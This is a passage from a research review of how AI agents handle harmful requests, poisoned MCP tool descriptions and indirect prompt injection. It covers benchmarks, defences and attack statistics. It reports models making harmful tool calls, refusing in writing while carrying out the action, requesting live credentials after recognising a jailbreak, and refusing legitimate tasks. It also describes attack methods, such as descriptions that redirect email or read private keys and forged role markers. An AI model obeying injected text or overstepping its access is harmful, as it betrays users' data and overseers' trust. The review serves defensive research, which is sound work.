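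Gupta and colleagues measured a similar signal and found it weaker with tools in four of their five models. They then reset the signal to its chat level to see whether the refusals would return. In Gemma, 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, but in the other four models only 13% to 34% did. Mostly, the models stopped calling tools altogether, and the calls they still made were nearly always unsafe. A weakened signal is thus part of the cause in some models, but far from all of it.

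Neither result shows that training on text is the cause. Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the difference arises in initial training, safety training or training to use tools. The dual pathway hypothesis also leaves some evidence unexplained. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models harmful questions about images, such as how to pick the pocket of the person shown. The tools were harmless, for zooming, tagging, reading text and running code on the image, and the researchers scored only the written answers. All 11 models refused less often when they had the tools. Safety training rewards written refusals, so something else must have weakened them.

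Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool results crowd out the original request. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, and repeating the request and image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The content of the results seems to have mattered little, since a fake zoom tool that returned the unchanged image produced almost the same failure rate as a real one.

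### Evidence that safety training does carry over

Models do withhold tool calls because of what a user wants. In the web-page experiment, Nawal and colleagues also asked for a plain summary of each page. The seven models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summary requests and 8% to 90% of the harmful ones. For GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the ranges were 93% to 99% and 21% to 44%.

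The team then rewrote 147 of the requests to find out what the models were responding to. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one, such as "describe", changed the rate of tool calls by an average of 19 percentage points, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. These figures are rough because the rewrites changed vocabulary as well as meaning, but the decision to call a tool seems to depend on more than the presence of an alarming word.

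Nawal and colleagues' training experiment is the most direct test of transfer. They trained each of the seven models on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. No example contained a tool or a tool call. After training, three models made fewer harmful calls while still calling the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The rate of harmful calls dropped by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on text alone can therefore change what a model does with a tool, which rules out any version of the dual pathway hypothesis in which the two processes are fully separate.

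The training did not work reliably. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of harmless calls also fell to 80.7%. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen 2.5 repeatedly output tool-call tokens. Each model was trained only once, with the same settings, so the failures may reflect those settings more than any limit on transfer. The three successes suggest only that transfer is possible, and some harmful calls remained.

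Mistral 7B also shows that a low rate of tool calls can be misleading. Before the extra training, it fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, so it would have ranked as the safest if only tool calls had been measured. But it answered most of the other harmful requests from its own knowledge, and 67% of all harmful requests ended in a harmful answer.

Some leading models refuse only slightly less often when they have tools for examining images. GPT-5.4's rate of failing to refuse rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 16.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7's rose by 4.7 points, to 25.5%. The largest rise was 12.6 points, in GLM-5V-Turbo. These rates measure failures in written answers, so a model could do well on them and still make harmful tool calls.

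In *Mind the GAP*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of the harmful runs under the neutral prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this lead to tool avoidance, because Claude made no calls in 74% of the runs, and among runs with at least one call, every model avoided the forbidden ones less than a quarter of the time. This explanation seems too harsh. In most of their workplaces, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that decided to refuse would normally make no call, and leaving out the runs without calls excludes its successful refusals. To detect real avoidance, researchers need to check whether the model also fails to use its tools on legitimate requests, as Gupta and colleagues did with Command R.

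Developers have also made progress since these models came out. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, although it also refuses more legitimate ones. The two models handled harmful requests in conversation about the same overall, so a chat test would not have shown most of the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it receives harmful requests as an agent, such as to help with fraud, but gives no figures.

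### From simulated tools to deployed agents

The rates in both studies measure how often models attempt harmful actions, not how often deployed agents do harm. Gupta and colleagues executed none of the models' tool calls. When Gemma requested the patient's file, it made up the patient number 12345, and a real records system might have returned an error. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools did return data, but without checking for a login or permission.

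The researchers also decided in advance which calls were forbidden. In a real hospital, the same tool call may be a crime or a doctor's ordinary work, depending on who is asking, and the model often has no way to find out. The rules used in the experiments handled this fairly well, wrongly flagging 3.8% of legitimate runs in *Mind the GAP* and 1.4% to 3.4% in *Behavior Beyond Text*. But the researchers designed those requests to be recognisably legitimate, and real requests are less clear-cut.

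The tests are too lenient in other ways. Each run in *Mind the GAP* began with one request, but a determined user can make another after a refusal. The paper also scored tool calls one at a time, so it would have missed harm that a user caused by combining several permitted calls.

The system prompt also matters, and it varies between deployments. GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 69% of harmful runs under the neutral prompt, 27% when the prompt included safety instructions and 84% when it encouraged tool use. A single failure rate for GPT-5.2 would therefore mean little without the prompt used. Safety instructions helped all six models in that study, but they are less dependable in small models. When Nawal and colleagues put warnings in both the system prompt and the tool's description, harmful calls fell from 57% to 43% on average across six models but rose slightly in one.

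The difference between how models behave in chat and how they behave with tools seems likely to hold outside the laboratory. It appeared with different models, tasks and scoring methods, and none of the simplifications above would obviously create it. An organisation deploying a model therefore can't infer from its good record in chat that it will refuse to misuse the organisation's tools.

Some models may also act because they assume another safeguard exists. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning and resolved not to bypass security. It then concluded that the tools' own access controls could check whether the user had permission, and requested four sets of live credentials, including a database password. The test environment blocked these calls, but they would have gone through in a system designed to leave the decision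 to the model.

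## When do models refuse a malicious tool's instructions?

A malicious tool's instruction may not contain anything that gives the model a reason to refuse, unlike an outright request for a patient's confidential file. Agents routinely read settings files, change email recipients and call one tool before another, and usually they should. Such an action is wrong only when nobody with the authority to ask for it did so, as with Ana's forwarded messages.

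To refuse for the right reason, a model has to work out who wrote each piece of text in its context and whether that person is allowed to give it instructions. An instruction to check permissions before editing a file, for example, might come from a careful developer or an attacker.

### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of how often poisoned descriptions work. It used 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools, and 1,312 attacks that language models drafted and people checked. (The version published at the AAAI conference, Wang and colleagues 2026, reports 1,348 attacks.) Each attack paired a harmless user request with a malicious tool, whose description sat in the system prompt beside the server's genuine tools. The researchers recorded which tools the agent called and with what inputs.

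An attack succeeded only if the agent did the harm with one of the genuine tools, so the malicious tool never had to run. The attacks came in three types:

| What the description does | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a useful tool and adds a harmful first step | A clock tool requires the agent to read a private key before telling the time | 36.7% |
| Sets a rule that adds a step to other tools' work | The agent must read the key before any file operation, as a "security check" | 26.7% |
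| Sets a rule that changes another tool's inputs | All email must go to a different address, for "secure routing" | 46.7% |

The test covered 20 agents, some of them the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, the worst performer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often but still refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training does little against these attacks because it teaches models to recognise harmful content, whereas the attacks use a trusted tool for a normal kind of task.

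### Attacks that fail without a refusal

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused less than 3% of the attacks and 34.3% succeeded, so more than 60% failed without a refusal. Across the models, most failed attacks had no visible effect, and the agent did what the user had asked. In another 18.9% of the failures, the agent called the malicious tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the attack was supposed to work through a genuine tool. For a real user it could be the worst outcome, since the attacker also controls the malicious tool's code.

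The same pattern appears when the hostile text is outside a tool description. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models longer jobs, such as debugging or deploying software, and planted instructions in files, file names and terminal output. No model refused in more than 1% of runs, yet the attacks succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models.

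A model that ignores an attack protects the user's data that time, but the user doesn't learn that one of her servers is hostile. The server stays connected, and its author can try again.

Refusing can also prevent a model from completing the user's task. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 245 multi-step tasks on real MCP servers, in areas such as financial analysis and managing code repositories. Each task contained one of 20 kinds of attack, and software checked separately whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. In one task, the user asked about a holding in Johnson & Johnson, and a poisoned description switched the company to Tesla. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked up Tesla. Kimi K2 detected a risk and refused to call any tool, which stopped the attack but left the user without an answer. Grok 4 also detected the attack, but still looked up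 Johnson & Johnson.

Few runs went as well as Grok's. Attack success rates ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3 235B to 48.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5 completed 46% of tasks without an attack and 16% under attack. About 15% of its failures under attack were refusals.

Newer models have since replaced many of these, and some of the newer ones refuse far more often. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tried 45 attacks on 18 models, using 12 frameworks and interfaces for building agents. They planted a secret in a file and set up a server to catch anything the agents sent out. In 530 usable runs, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, and the attack succeeded 8 times. In the remaining runs, about 300, the attack failed without an explicit refusal. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 17 times, and the attack succeeded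 77 times.

A model that explicitly objects to a malicious instruction may still follow it. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only 10 times, but in 4 of those cases the model correctly identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful tool call anyway. Similarly, some models refused a user's request in writing while carrying it out.

The low rates for the newest models may also not hold for new kinds of attack. Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques and used the same ones against every model, so a developer could have trained its model on similar examples.

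### Are abler models easier to deceive?

Wang and colleagues report that more capable models are often more susceptible, because poisoned descriptions exploit their skill at following instructions. This is plausible. A weak model may overlook a rule buried in a tool's description, or try to follow it and get the call wrong. Some of the results fit: attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo 14.9% of the time and against the newer GPT-4o mini 61.8% of the time. Reasoning also made things worse. The clearest evidence comes from the Qwen3 models, which the researchers tested with reasoning on and off:

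| Attack success | 8B | 14B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 14.0% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 17.2% |
| Reasoning on | 41.8% | 27.1% | 58.5% | 50.6% |

Turning reasoning on added 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. Size itself had no consistent effect. Wang and colleagues point out that the 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one, but the 14-billion model did better than the 8-billion one, and the largest did better than the 32-billion one.

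Other studies also find little connection between attack success and a model's size or general ability. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 42.5% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on ordinary tasks, but attacks on it succeeded only 27.1% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues compared attack success with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found a weak negative correlation (−0.28), with more capable models slightly harder to deceive.

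Zong and colleagues report a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but the finding depends on how usefulness is measured. Across their 13 models, those that completed more tasks under attack resisted fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.57). Completing tasks under attack is a poor measure of ability, however, because a model that refuses, as Kimi did, also fails the task. When the researchers used success on the same kind of tasks without attacks, the correlation was 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. They also found no significant difference between reasoning models and others. That comparison is weaker than the one for Qwen3 because the models differ in much besides reasoning.

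The July 2026 results make a simple link with ability harder still to defend:

| Model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models are much harder to deceive than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model is twice as easy to deceive as its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each developer invested in safety training. This inference is reasonable, but they have no data on that training.

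The strangest result is DeepSeek-R1's attack success rate, which is 3.6% here but was 70.9% in Wang and colleagues' test, the second highest of all. Part of the difference may be that Wang and colleagues needed only a single harmful call, while many of the later attacks needed the agent to read a file and then send it somewhere. R1 may have resisted these longer attacks, or it may have been bad at using the tools. Shaikh and Montaruli can't tell which, because they didn't measure how well the models did the same tasks without an attack. A low attack success rate is convincing only if the model also does its ordinary work, and Command R and Mistral 7B, discussed earlier, rarely used their tools.

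More capable models are probably better at carrying out an attacker's instructions, but also easier to train to notice where those instructions came from. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the developer.

### Requests that only look harmless

John Halloran, a researcher at the US contractor Leidos, has studied how much refusals depend on wording. In earlier work, he and Brandon Radosevich found that Llama 3 models refused requests for remote access to a computer when the requests included words such as "hack", "backdoor" or "steal", but carried out the same requests without those words. Halloran calls a harmful request that lacks the usual cues a falsely benign attack.

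In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) built a large set of such requests from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public catalogue of known security flaws. About 34,000 entries involved running malicious code, gaining remote access, stealing credentials or attacking Linux systems. GPT-4o turned each into a series of Linux commands and judged whether an agent could do the same with the ten tools of MCP's Filesystem server, which read, write, move and search files. That left 1,150 feasible attacks. GPT-4o then worked out the tool calls for each attack and wrote a friendly request for it. One is a polite request to look through a program's logs, which might contain hints about credentials. Halloran kept 115 for testing and used the other 1,035 as examples.

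*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, giving each model every request ten times. As released, none refused more than 35% of the time on average. Halloran then tried two ways to improve them.

The first was preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers to the same request and adjusts it to favour the better one. For a harmful request, the better answer was a refusal and the worse one was the series of tool calls that would carry it out. For a harmless request, the better answer was the right tool call and the worse one was a call to a tool that does the opposite, such as writing a file instead of reading it. The standard method, direct preference optimization, tries to increase this quantity:

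margin = log(new probability of better answer ÷ old probability) − log(new probability of worse answer ÷ old probability)

The margin grows when the better answer becomes more likely or the worse one less likely. Measuring both against the old probabilities helps keep the model close to its previous behaviour. Halloran also tried SafeDPO, a variant that uses extra labels marking answers as safe or unsafe. Neither method got any model above 47%.

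The second approach leaves the model unchanged and adds examples to its prompt at run time. Software converts each new request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the stored good and bad examples with the most similar numbers. It puts these in the system prompt with an instruction to follow the good ones and avoid the bad ones. Halloran calls this RAG-Pref, after retrieval-augmented generation, the technique of looking up relevant text and giving it to a model.

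| Average refusal rate | As released | Best after preference training | Retrieval only | Best with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 45% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 40% | 28% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 47% | 63% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 16% | 19% | 64% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14% | 15% | 59% | 59% |

Retrieval is also quick to set up. Preparing the examples for the 14-billion-parameter model took about six seconds, compared with 13 hours of preference training, although the longer prompts made the model about 30% slower to run. The bad examples were essential, because with only good ones, two of the models refused less often than with no examples.

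Halloran proves, under his assumptions, that adding bad examples reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. The proof shows only that the examples influence the answer, and they could in principle make it less safe. The evidence that the method works comes from the measured refusals.

The 97% is the best result for one model, and it's an average over repeated attempts. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so the 2025 paper also reports a strict rate, which counts a request as refused only if the model refused it all ten times. For Llama 3.1 8B with preference training and retrieval, the strict rate was 79.8%, so the model failed to refuse about a fifth of the harmful requests at least once. The 14-billion-parameter model with retrieval alone refused 64.3% of the time on average, but its strict rate was 19.3%.

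Refusing more is useful only if the model still does legitimate work. The 2025 paper tested this with 171 harmless requests for the same file tools, and the models accepted nearly all of them under every method. However, Halloran chose the refusal-detection software partly because it could mark every answer to those requests as accepted, which weakens this evidence. The 2026 paper checks general conversation instead and doesn't report a test on harmless tool tasks.

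Requests that could be either harmless or malicious are harder to handle. A system administrator may have good reason to search a program's logs for exposed credentials, but the wording of the request doesn't show whether an administrator sent it. Halloran generated the harmless requests by asking Claude for useful tasks that people in various jobs might set, so probably few of them are ambiguous. The training pairs also included no examples where helping was preferred to refusing, since the worse answer to a harmless request was always a wrong tool call.

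The test requests and the stored examples also come from the same process, which used one model to write them and one set of ten tools. A test request is therefore likely to closely resemble some of the examples, while a real attacker's request may not. Halloran leaves to future work the case of an attacker who knows the examples and words the request to differ from them.

For malicious tools, the main limitation of the refusal tests is that they put the harmful request in the user's own query. Halloran's 2025 paper warns that attackers can post such requests online for agents to find, but the tests don't place them in a web page or a tool's description. The tests therefore measure whether a model recognises a harmful action behind polite wording, but not whether it recognises that an instruction came from someone with no right to give it.

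### What refusals depend on

Llama 3's reaction to "hack" and "steal" suggests that explicitly harmful wording helps a model refuse. Zong and colleagues found a similar effect when they added a safety prompt that told models to stop if they saw a suspicious operation. Attacks that ran malicious code or stole credentials succeeded about 21 percentage points less often, but subtler attacks that relied on a malicious tool having almost the same name as a trusted one succeeded 9 points more often. Overall, the success rate barely changed, falling from 39.9% to 38.7%.

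It is hard to predict which wording will make a model refuse. Wang and colleagues added a tag that marked the hostile instruction as important, which raised their attacks' average success rate by 2 points. But against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tag cut the success rate of attacks that changed another tool's inputs from 48% to 6%. Adding a cruder command to ignore all previous instructions caused no such drop.

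A model can also refuse an instruction because of where it came from. The best evidence for this is Opus 4.8's refusals, in which the model objected to text in a tool's description even though the users' requests were harmless. Other models treat a description as trustworthy advice. When Zong and colleagues added alarming warnings to the descriptions of harmless tools, all four models they tried still used the tools, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 responded to the warnings by making new code repositories private. Following a description in this way is sensible when the description is honest, but attackers rely on models doing so.

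Where an instruction appears can also affect whether it influences the model at all. Wang and colleagues took hostile instructions that an earlier test had placed in tool outputs and moved them into tool descriptions. The moved instructions almost never worked on Qwen3 8B, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time with reasoning on. The researchers suspect that the model overlooks a bare command among the other descriptions unless the command states when it applies and gives a reason. The moved instructions failed because they didn't influence the model, not because it judged their source and refused.

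A model can take an instruction's source into account only if the host reports that source correctly. Some of Zong and colleagues' attacks tampered with messages inside the host, for example by making an ordinary request appear to come from an administrator. This false identity worked every time against all 13 models, and attacks on the host succeeded 82% of the time overall. A malicious server could not normally tamper with messages in this way, but the result shows that a model can do little when the information about who is speaking is false.

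Models find instructions to take ordinary actions the hardest to refuse. Zong and colleagues' poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 71% of the time when they gave the agent a pretext for using a different tool, but 8% of the time when they told it to contact an unsafe web address. The pattern isn't perfectly consistent, because changing a tool's inputs was the most successful method in Wang and colleagues' test, while the nearest equivalent in Zong and colleagues' succeeded only about 19% of the time. Wang and colleagues gave every attack a plausible reason, which may explain some of the difference.

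Two other studies suggest that newer models have improved less at resisting attacks in which each step looks normal. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on tools that web pages offer to agents. One attack that relied on a misleading description succeeded 75% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6. Two attacks that only required the malicious tool to be available succeeded, on average, 94% and 100% of the time across the newer models. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, attacks that combined several tools did the most damage to every model. A model that judges each call in such an attack separately might find nothing wrong.

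Some attacks contain no instruction for the model to refuse. A malicious tool's description can praise the tool as the best and most reliable available, so that the agent picks it over a safer one. This worked nearly half the time on the models Zong and colleagues tested, and the safety prompt made it work more often.

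## How far can a model be trained to ignore injected instructions?

Developers now train models to finish the user's task and ignore any instructions planted along the way, as Grok 4 did with the question about Johnson & Johnson. This is a different skill from refusing, since Halloran's examples only taught models which actions to decline. If a model abandons the whole task whenever it meets a planted instruction, anyone who can post a comment can stop it working.

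The model also cannot ignore every instruction in outside text, since a user may tell it to do whatever a colleague asks for in an email. It has to follow such instructions, but only as far as they serve the user's request.

### Ranking the sources of text

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposed ranking the sources of a model's text and training the model to defer to the higher-ranked source when two conflict. The idea was modeled on operating systems, which give programs different levels of privilege. The paper compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine.

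The first version of the instruction hierarchy had three levels. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflicting instructions, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). It first trained the model to imitate good answers, then rewarded it for answers that people preferred. A suitable example for the Sacramento assistant would pair a forecast containing an injected instruction to forward mail with the answer the model should give if the instruction weren't there. The 2026 paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and gives more weight in training to the most serious violations, such as letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules.

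Many injected instructions don't openly conflict with any other instruction. The user asked the model to send Ana the forecast, but never said to keep the user's own other messages private. The model has to infer that the user wouldn't want an extra step that comes from a low-ranked source, which takes judgement about the task as well as a ranking of sources.

The ranking also depends on labels that the host supplies. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes how models learn to trust these labels even without special training, because in most chat logs and records of agents' work the model does what the system prompt asks. This trust makes false labels useful to attackers. The paper cites earlier attacks that forged the markers between roles, so that a tool's output appeared to come from someone with more authority.

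A poisoned tool description may not need a forged label, because it already sits beside the developer's instructions and a model that ranks text by position alone would rank them equally. Labels can also get lost when a host has the model summarize a long history, because the model may repeat a tool's text in its own words. Willison highlights a related case from 2026, in which OpenAI found that some models in training inserted instructions to themselves in such summaries.

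### Training against an attacker

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and then train it on the attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to write injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the original request. The company reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. The training clearly helped. In a test involving email, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek.

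A model can learn only from the attacks it encounters in training, so OpenAI also trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-Red is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. A varied group of defending models trains against it at the same time, so each side faces an opponent that keeps improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

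OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train the models it sells. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a test of direct injection, in which the attacker is the user, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) adds that attacks through tools and outside content, the route a malicious tool uses, succeeded more often.

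### Checking text before the model acts on it

A developer can also add a classifier, a separate program trained to recognise injected instructions. Google's protections for Gemini include such classifiers, a filter for suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls probes, inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it.

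A classifier has a single task, so other work doesn't distract it as it does the model. But it is also trained and makes mistakes, and some hostile text resembles ordinary work. The fake Sentry errors looked like repair advice, and a false statement that someone has already fixed a security problem isn't an instruction. Tool descriptions are even harder to classify, because legitimate ones are full of commands to the model. Anthropic says its probes inspect tool results, so it's unclear whether they would catch a poisoned description.

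### What the laboratories report

The most comparable figures come from a benchmark built by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, together with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its attacks come from public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. Gray Swan selected about 1,800 that worked well across several models. The attacks cover coding, tool use and computer use, in which a model operates a graphical interface as a person would. The score is the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

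| Model | Safeguards against injection | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Off | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Off | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | On | – | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Possibly on | – | – | 9.2% |

The GPT-6 Astra figure is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which gives 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The others are from Anthropic, which puts most rival models between 24% and 53%. Both companies published these figures in September 2026 and have since released newer models. These are covered in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November.

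The comparison isn't quite fair to Anthropic, whose models ran without their injection safeguards. But Anthropic leaves out models that competitors had targeted, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better against it. The two companies also used slightly different sets of attacks.

Attackers' success rates differed greatly across the three settings, which averages don't show. Within 15 attempts, attackers breached Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of computer-use scenarios, 0.3% of coding scenarios and none of the tool-use scenarios. The tool-use result is very good, and it is the most relevant to malicious tools.

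In OpenAI's internal tests, which use attacks generated by GPT-Red, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. But one model's score is a poor guide to a related model's. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol also resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but failed against indirect ones at nearly 14 times Astra's rate.

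### When the attacker adapts

Most of these scores come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can write new ones. Anthropic's own figures show that the score depends on which attacks are in the collection. In July 2026, Opus 5 had a 2.0% breach rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, its breach rate was 4.8%.

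An adaptive test adjusts its attacks to the defence. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives the reason for testing this way: weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. SecurityBrief reports that when Google DeepMind tried several defences from the wider research community, they worked well against basic attacks but less well against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) similarly used stronger adaptive attacks to get past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A low attack success rate in the paper that introduces a defence may therefore mean only that its designers didn't attack it hard enough.

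Public competitions supply this pressure by having many people devise attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to break the rules set for them. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. When the organisers reused a selection of the attacks, most models failed nearly every test within ten attempts, and the attacks also worked on models that were not in the competition.

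Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later competition devoted to indirect attacks. They collected 2,679 successful attacks across 41 kinds of harmful behaviour. They keep most of the attack texts private, but give each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and share the full data with the UK and US government institutes. Sharing the attacks helps laboratories repair their models, but later models may do well partly because their developers had seen similar attacks.

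Anthropic's September results include the clearest recent example of what a better attacker can do. Gray Swan's Shade, an automated attacker, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. These are the results with the models' step-by-step reasoning on:

| Model | Successful attempts, earlier attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on | Scenarios breached, probes on |
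|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 went from resisting more than 97% of attempts to resisting fewer than 10%, and from looking safer than both Fable models to looking worse than either. The same caution applies to VentureBeat's February report that all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed, because that result was against the attackers of the time.

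On three of the four models, the probes blocked most of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But an attacker who could keep trying still breached at least 35 of the 40 scenarios for every model with the probes on.

Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than a real attack, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and repeated attempts may expose them. This objection is fair for a private system inside a company but weaker for a popular coding agent, since someone who writes a malicious server can install the same product and practise on it unobserved.

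Another safeguard complicates the Fable 5.1 results. When Anthropic's classifiers detect a possible cybersecurity risk, they pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but that doesn't prove it would have resisted the rest, because the classifiers may have diverted the most dangerous ones. Whether it would have resisted them hardly matters to a user whose task was hijacked after a safeguard against misuse passed it to the older model.

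The newer models did much better in other tests. In computer use, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. Anthropic also tested its models as browser agents in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. With the probes and a second classifier that checks the model's actions, none did. But these attacks were written for Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to the newer model or its safeguards.

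### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model resists 99% of injection attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. To keep the risk below 1% over 100 attempts, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000.

By the same calculation, if OpenAI's internal attacks were independent attempts, Astra's 99.79% would mean that a hundred of them had about a 19% chance of breaching the model at least once, and a thousand had about an 88% chance. For GPT-6 Sol, at 97.13%, a hundred would have a 95% chance.

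Real attempts aren't independent, and published results let us see the difference. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat:

| Model and test | Breached in 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
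| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 9% | 6.5% |

In every case the formula overstates the danger, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose there are 100 assistants, and a certain attack always works on one of them and never on the other 99. The attack's average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each assistant, only one has been breached. When failures cluster like this, the average user is safer than the formula suggests, but anyone using a vulnerable assistant is much less safe.

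Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the chance of success rises over repeated attempts, while the formula assumes it stays at 1%. A rate measured on fixed attacks can therefore badly understate the danger, as the two versions of Shade showed for Opus 5.

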